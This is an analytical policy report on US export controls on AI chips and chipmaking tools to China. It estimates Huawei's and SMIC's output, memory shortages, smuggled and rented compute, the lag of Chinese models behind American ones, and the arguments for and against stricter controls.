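| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Main restrictions on China | China's position in late 2026 |
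|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and AMD (US) | Licences for advanced chips and some design software | Many capable designers, led by Huawei |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | No machines of the most advanced type; licences for some others | Relies on imported machines; has reportedly built a prototype of the most advanced type |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | No advanced AI chips from foreign factories; limits on many tools | SMIC packs transistors half as densely as TSMC |
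| Memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | US controls on HBM since December 2024 | CXMT makes small quantities and discards most of them |
| Packaging | TSMC; toolmakers such as Besi (Netherlands) and EV Group (Austria) | Few limits on the machines that bond dies together | Large, experienced industry |

Lithography is the tightest bottleneck in the chipmaking supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest details and cost more than $100 million each. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block their sale to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted a much wider range of chipmaking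 tools. Japan and the Netherlands, the only other countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, soon imposed similar limits.

Congress may now tighten these controls through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which is meant to bring allied countries' limits on tools into line with Washington's. The bill is in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. But in 2025 lawmakers dropped another chip measure from that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

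ASML can still sell many older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to China, which is an obvious gap for allies to close. A ban on further sales would slow the growth of Chinese factories but leave them the machines they already own. Those machines need parts and repairs, so a ban on servicing could hurt the factories sooner.

### What SMIC can make

SMIC prints details finer than its DUV machines can manage in one pass by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI expects this method to limit SMIC to roughly the level TSMC calls 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports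 that SMIC has improved the density of Huawei's flagship phone processor but still trails foreign rivals significantly in efficiency.

Scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly developed a prototype EUV machine, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. Machines that depend on second-hand parts are hard to build in quantity, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made EUV machines to be ready for production until after 2030.

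SMIC's yield, the share of its dies that work, is secret. But one flaw can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones:

share of good dies = e^(−flaws per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of SMIC's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same rate of flaws, only about 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work, and AI chips often use dies around that size. Huawei has apparently adapted by using smaller dies. Its Ascend 910C, the company's best AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the assumed rate of flaws, this change would raise the share of working dies from 18 to 35 percent.

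SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) see SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

For Huawei, though, memory is probably a tighter limit than SMIC's production capacity. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and thought Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer. If 35 percent of the dies work and each chip needs two, 20,000 wafers a month would supply almost six million chips a year. If only 10 percent work, they would supply about 1.7 million, which is still more than the 1.5 million Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make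 this year.

### The memory shortage

Chinese companies prepared for the US controls on HBM by buying as much as they could beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks, mostly for Huawei, and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output this year shows how the company is coping:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
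| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of Huawei's chips would therefore use Chinese HBM, and half would have no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's request, which takes a lot of calculation but less data movement. Generating the answer requires the chip to read the model's weights repeatedly, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

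Even 240,000 may be too high. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun making HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October it sent samples to two Chinese chip designers. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) puts its yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with roughly 70 percent at SK hynix. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, sees CXMT's decision to proceed despite these yields as a sign of China's memory shortage.

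*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume in late November. Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, so outside estimates are harder to check.

The HBM shortage should ease. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's forecasts, expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The ratio of Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to what Chinese factories provide to Huawei would then fall from 73 to 11. By that point, the weakness of Huawei's processors would matter almost as much as the shortage of memory.

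### Huawei's chips

The Ascend 950DT calculates about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT on the low-precision arithmetic that companies often use for inference. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead on paper to grow to a factor of about 17.5 next year.

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its newest system links up to 8,192 Ascends, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Connecting so many chips works best when the software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

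In September Huawei moved the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Huawei also admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). An earlier launch won't help much if Huawei can't get enough memory.

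Packaging offers Huawei a way around SMIC's limits. The company plans to stack two or more processor layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors in the same area. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines this requires. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

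Huawei is starting with phone processors because they are small and run cool. At Epoch AI's 70 percent yield, about half of two-layer phone chips would have two good dies, compared with about 1 percent of those with 800 mm² dies. Factories can improve those odds by testing dies before bonding them. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack much denser dies.

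### Half of one market, 4 percent of another

The market research firm TrendForce, cited by CSIS, expects Chinese companies to supply 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of these companies, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The two forecasts are compatible because export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of the Chinese market.

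Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than smugglers are thought to have brought into China in 2024 and 2025 together. If these chips made up half of the Chinese market by computing power, the whole market would be 1.76 million H100-equivalents, less than 8 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship worldwide. Huawei can therefore win its home market while remaining a very small producer by world standards. Market shares also count chips by brand, wherever the parts come from. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through a front company, and Korean memory.

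Other low estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An Institute for Progress estimate, cited in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of all American AI compute production, including that of companies other than Nvidia. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives less than 1 percent, but counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips.

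Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's volume before. In 2025 the US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because he had calculated that even this many chips would provide only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. But these underestimates are a reason to distrust precise forecasts for 2028 or 2030, especially those that assume Huawei gets little foreign memory.

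### Does denial speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls have given China's chip industry willing customers, which subsidies could not do. For decades Beijing urged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, but they mostly preferred better foreign ones. Once Washington might cut off their foreign supplies at any time, they began buying Chinese products as insurance. According to CSIS, Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15 percent of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened and 35 percent in 2025. Each sale also gives a Chinese toolmaker money and experience. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy institute, similarly warns that the effective ban on Nvidia's H20 chip would speed up China's efforts to replace the chip.

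Huawei's AI chip revenue fits this argument. The company expects about $12 billion this year, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Those companies would probably have bought many more Nvidia chips if they could have.

But China's push for self-sufficiency in chips is older than the controls. It began its largest chip programme in 2014 and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. Self-sufficiency was already a top industrial policy goal before the United States restricted the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019, as another CSIS analysis notes. The programme's target was for China to make 70 percent of the chips it used by 2025, but China reached only about 30 percent. So even without the controls, China would still have spent heavily on replacing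 foreign technology, and it would have had better machines for the work.

Banning chip sales to China protects Huawei from its strongest competitor, while banning sales of chipmaking tools limits what SMIC and CXMT can make for Huawei. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. This is speculative, since SMIC would still have had to learn to use the machines well. But the tool controls have clearly slowed China's chipmaking, whereas the chip controls did not stop Chinese developers from building strong models. Chinese toolmakers have gained most in equipment for older chips, where foreign suppliers face fewer restrictions.

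Chinese products' share of the Chinese market is therefore a poor test of whether denial has backfired. It rises when a good foreign product disappears, even if the local one hasn't improved. A better test is how many advanced chips China makes compared with how many it would have made without the controls, and the evidence suggests it makes far fewer.

Washington could try to weaken Huawei by selling China more chips while still withholding chipmaking tools, but this would give China more compute immediately. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would have supplied more computing power than China could otherwise add in a year until 2028 or 2029. Beijing can also protect Huawei by limiting purchases of American chips. CSIS reports that Beijing has encouraged companies to avoid them "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning to cap imports. Ma (2026), in the Global Times article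 *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, quotes Chinese industry observers who say that the switch to domestic chips will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Global Times has a political interest in that message, but if it is true, selling more chips would do little to slow Huawei.

The critics' case is more convincing over the long term. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". Huawei's founder has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. China has missed similar targets before. But Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth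 of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but six to nine times all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025.

### The Soviet precedent

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and other communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1950 to 1994. Its members agreed on lists of goods to restrict, including advanced computers.

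The Soviet Union had talented computer designers and built some impressive machines, but in the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360, partly to use the software that already existed for it. The first copies appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. Soviet agents and front companies also obtained Western machines. In 1983, for example, West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer that were being shipped to Moscow.

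By the 1980s the Soviet bloc made most of its own computers, but it was years behind the West. Its engineers copied Western designs, which were old by the time the copies were finished. Huawei faces some of the same difficulty because it aims to match today's Nvidia performance several years from now.

CoCom's export controls were not the only reason the Soviet Union lagged in computing. Soviet factories answered to planners more than to customers, so they had little reason to make computers reliable or cheap, and there was no large consumer market to pay for better chips. China is much better placed to catch up because it has fiercely competitive companies, the world's largest electronics industry and engineers who have worked at the leading foreign firms. But CoCom never had a chokepoint as narrow as EUV lithography, where one Dutch company can withhold a machine that nobody else sells.

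### Why North Korea can't do the same

North Korea has no realistic way to make advanced AI chips. China is still well behind despite an estimated $150 billion in public funding, which is about five times North Korea's annual economic output. The UN ban on industrial machinery covers chipmaking tools, which are much harder to smuggle than chips because an EUV machine weighs about 165 tonnes and needs specialists from the manufacturer to install and maintain it. Even with the tools, North Korea would lack the steady electricity, pure chemicals and thousands of experienced engineers that a modern chip factory needs.

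It also needs far too few chips to justify a factory. With the die size and yield used above, one wafer holds enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950s. A thousand chips would take only 40 wafers, while SMIC's advanced lines can process about 2,000 a day.

A North Korean buyer would do better to get finished chips from China. As Huawei's output grows, China will have more chips that no American company has handled and no American tracking system covers. Selling them to North Korea would still break the UN ban, but it would be up to China to enforce it.

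## How far the controls have held Chinese AI back

Chinese developers use chips made by Huawei and its domestic rivals, and supplement them with American chips that they import, smuggle or rent. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. China might have far more compute without the controls, so smuggling and renting on that scale don't prove that the controls have failed.

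### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the compute from each source separately, mostly up to the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
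| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Smuggled and rented chips make up 52 percent of this total. Grunewald's "almost half" is slightly lower, but the difference means little when the ranges are so wide. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because ChinaTalk based its 2024 smuggling figure on an estimate Grunewald co-wrote for CNAS. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's compute. Its estimate differs because it leaves out rented chips and assumes more smuggling.

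Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which supplied nearly half of the legally imported compute. Huawei accounts for about 78 percent of the compute from domestic chips, although foreign companies made the processor dies or memory in many of those chips.

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up the known clusters, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia, then raised the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the true figure probably near the low end.

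Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their best models in Southeast Asia. A ChinaTalk article questions whether such training is feasible, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre, but a reader objected to this and seems right. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, so it hardly matters if an engineer's command arrives a fraction of a second late.

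ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* starts instead from what Chinese developers need. It estimates that they use about 430,000 H100-equivalents to serve their models and 128,000 to train them, and assumes that these make up 20 percent of China's total, which also gives 2.8 million. This total depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which comes from conversations and other people's estimates. At 30 percent, the total would be 1.9 million.

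Another comment on the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without rented chips.

### The American lead in compute

The leading chip designers have supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, by the count ChinaTalk uses, so Chinese companies have access to about 14 percent of the total. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. That is about 15 million H100-equivalents, or just over five times China's total.

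The American lead looks smaller when measured in chips rather than computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. Together with the compute estimates, these counts imply that the average chip in China has about 40% of the computing power of an H100, while the average chip in the United States has slightly more than an H100.

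### How far behind the models are

Researchers measure the lag between Chinese and American models by scoring both on the same tests and checking how long Chinese models take to match American scores. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of tests into one number. American companies have built every model that has led the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

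More recent estimates disagree. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) assessed Kimi K3 a day after Moonshot announced it in July. K3 ranked third on an independent index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable on 12. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published by a state newspaper, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

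A gap of 3 percent doesn't translate into a specific number of months, because the last few points on a test can be much harder to gain than the first. A lag in months can also mislead. When the leaders improve quickly, a developer only a few months behind can still lack important abilities. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That lag represented a difference in ability about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

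SPAR (2026), a research project that tracks 447 models, found that the measured gap between the two countries also varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. Developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, but Chinese developers inflated theirs no more than American ones did. None of these comparisons can include models that outsiders haven't tested. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, for instance, so the real lag may be longer than the lag between publicly available models.

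### One good model or millions of copies

China has more than enough compute to train a strong model. At 40 percent utilisation, the 128,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk assigns to training could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less compute than that. China's compute shortage makes it harder to run many experiments before the main training run and to serve many users after it.

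China has the compute to run far fewer AI agents than the United States. About 1,700 H100s can run 10,000 agents on Kimi K3, each writing 40 tokens a second. If used for nothing else, China's compute could run about 16 million such agents, or one for every 85 people, and US compute could run about 88 million, or one for every four people, though it also serves many customers abroad. These figures ignore differences in memory. Counting them would raise the estimate for the H20 and lower it for some of Huawei's chips.

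Chinese companies have found ways to serve more people with the chips they have. SemiAnalysis describes two such methods, the first of which is to process requests in large batches, so that a chip reads the model's weights once for many users. This saves computing power but makes each user wait longer. The second is to split the work between machines, with some processing users' requests and others generating the answers.

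The chip shortage does much less to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind the American lead in chips and cloud services can also run Chinese models. A company in Brazil can run Kimi K3 on an American cloud without using any of China's chips. So if Washington wants to keep the world using American models, chip controls are poorly suited to that aim.

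### What would China have done without the controls?

Nobody can compare the lag before and after the controls began, because the first controls date from October 2022, about when modern chatbots appeared, and Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023. Chinese developers might have trailed by several months even without the controls, since American companies started earlier and had more money to spend.

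Without the controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware. The controls also meant that Chinese companies got less computing power for their money. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s. At $40,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, that would have bought 450,000 H100s, with about twice the total computing power of the H20s. The difference mattered less for serving models, because the H20 has fast memory.

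It is possible to estimate roughly how long a lag the present compute gap should cause. Ho and colleagues' formula, with its k of 0.168, gives the effect of extra training compute on capability. On their scale, the best models improved by 1.05 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about 0.036 points a month. If Chinese and American developers use equally good methods, and their training runs differ by the same ratio as their countries' total compute, then

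lag in months = 0.168 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ 0.036

A fivefold American lead implies a lag of about seven and a half months, close to the seven that Epoch AI measured. The match could be a coincidence. The same lead implies a lag of only four or five months with the lower value of k implied by the Llama 3.1 models. A Chinese company can also narrow the gap for one model by putting an unusually large share of its chips into training it.

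Because China's lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, controls on compute are much better at limiting the scale of Chinese AI than at delaying its best models, even if the exact figures are wrong. Each doubling of the gap adds only about three months to the lag, but it halves the number of agents that China can run relative to the United States.

Distillation, or training on American models' answers, makes it even harder to tell what the controls have achieved. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those based on the country's own chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The second group includes capabilities gained through smuggled compute, stolen secrets and distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may have a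 large influence and would be relatively easy to reduce.

If distillation is making up for scarce compute, the seven-month lag may understate the controls' effect. But a developer with plenty of chips would also have reason to distil, because it saves time and money. Anthropic's counts of fraudulent exchanges with Claude can't show how much of the distillation the controls caused.

The same problem arises with efficiency. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the controls to a faster rollout of Chinese chips and the growing use of Chinese models that need little compute. A shortage of chips probably pushed Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. But American developers, who had far more chips, also improved their methods very quickly, so Chinese developers would surely have found many of the same improvements without the controls.

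Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their AI ambitions, according to testimony published by the Hudson Institute. Their complaint is more believable because Beijing wants companies to celebrate Chinese chips, although executives also have an interest in blaming Washington when they fall behind. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, which supports the complaint.

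### Changing rules on both sides

The US has reversed its policy several times. In July 2025 it lifted its short ban on selling the H20 chip to China, and in December it allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power.

Very few H200s have reached China. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 entered the mainland in the first eleven months, accounting for 1.4 percent of the compute in ChinaTalk's total. Tencent gets almost as much compute from a single rental in Japan. Megaspeed bought more than three times as many Nvidia chips as mainland China received under the new licences.

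Beijing seems to have been the main obstacle. It told companies to avoid American chips unless they really needed them, and it planned to limit imports. TrendForce (2026) wrote in August that China might ease its restrictions on the H200, but that shipments remained highly uncertain. It expected domestic chips to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market this year. Its better-known forecast of 50 percent covers the whole Chinese AI chip market.

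Enforcement has been just as inconsistent. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials, and delayed blacklisting the company for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to its blacklist on 23 November, after the scandal broke.

The AI Overwatch Act would remove some of this discretion. According to The Business Times, it would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and certain other countries for a minimum of 18 months. The House's final version of the annual defence bill included it on 9 December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. The administration already refuses to allow Blackwells to go to China, so the Act would mostly prevent it from reversing that decision. It would not end H200 sales,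 which Faisal says Washington still allows case by case.

In October 2025 the Trump administration was reportedly considering allowing sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip with half the performance of Nvidia's B300 at half the price. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) estimated that the American lead in compute would be 31-fold with no exports or smuggling, but less than fourfold if Washington allowed those sales. The lower figure assumes China would buy the chips in large numbers, which looks less certain after Beijing's response to the H200.

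Reversals also weaken both approaches. They give Chinese companies a reason to order from Huawei even when American sales are legal, so Nvidia loses customers and Washington loses whatever influence it hoped to gain from China's dependence.

### A large cost despite the leaks

Supporters of the controls can accept every estimate of smuggling and renting and still argue that the policy works. American companies have several times as much compute as China, and China's own factories can't close the gap soon. China could also lose the use of much of the compute it has, because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips and Washington can order foreign data centres to stop renting theirs out. About 13 percent of China's rented compute is in the United States, where BIS's November rule doesn't apply, but the rule could in principle affect most of the rest, roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents or nearly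 a third of China's total compute.

Rhodium Group modelled what Washington could gain by closing the leaks. It compared a deal that would let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers with strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
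|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement would help the American lead most if China's chip industry does poorly. If the industry does well, the lead shrinks to between three and five whatever Washington does. Enforcing the controls on chipmaking tools may therefore matter more by 2030 than enforcing the rules on chips.

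The strongest argument for strict controls is based on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If models soon do most AI research, a country with five times the compute can run five times as many automated researchers, and its lead might grow. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its advantage. They also think American companies can slow down for safety only if China does too.

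Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others reply that AI-assisted research is a normal step in AI development. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. There isn't yet good evidence on whether extra compute for automated research produces a lasting lead, and any new methods could leak to China, as earlier ones have. But if Anthropic's argument is right, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it did for earlier models.

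tilmanr and Schaeffer's division between homegrown and US-derived capabilities also bears on the idea of slowing down. If Chinese models depend heavily on copying American ones, an American slowdown would leave less to copy and would slow China too. If they depend mostly on China's own work, China could catch up. The present lag can't tell us which of these would happen.

### A short delay at a high price

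Opponents argue that seven months is a short lag after four years of controls, and that Chinese companies still publish models that come close to the best American ones. Half of China's compute comes through leaks, and the controls have given Huawei customers that it could not have won in open competition. Opponents add that the controls have caused at most seven months of delay so far, because some of the lag would exist without them.

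The controls could have delayed Chinese AI by more than its present lag, because a Chinese company might have taken the lead without them. This seems unlikely, given how much more American companies spend, but the measured lag can't rule it out. Opponents tend to judge the controls by how good the best Chinese model is, but the controls do much more to limit how many copies China can run than to limit the quality of its best model.

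Losing sales in China hurts Nvidia less at the moment than it might seem, because it can probably sell almost anything it makes elsewhere. Suppliers can't keep up with demand, and some buyers have offered twice the normal price to secure supplies. IFP argues that the wafers, memory and packaging that go into an H200 for China would almost certainly go into chips for American customers instead. The long-term loss could be larger. Chinese programmers who learn to write for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia when supplies improve, and Huawei could eventually compete with Nvidia outside China.

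China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports give opponents of the controls their best argument. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of essential materials. If he is right, Beijing has already used its own export controls to loosen American ones. Rhodium Group thinks fear of retaliation is one reason Washington will probably continue to mix strict controls with concessions.

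ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* suggests that legislation could reduce this risk, because the president could tell Xi Jinping that Congress had left him no choice. That would help only if Beijing believed him, and China could still retaliate to try to change Congress's mind. But China can't use rare earths this way indefinitely. Each time it withholds them, other countries have more reason to pay for their own mines and magnet factories, much as American controls have encouraged China to make its own chips.
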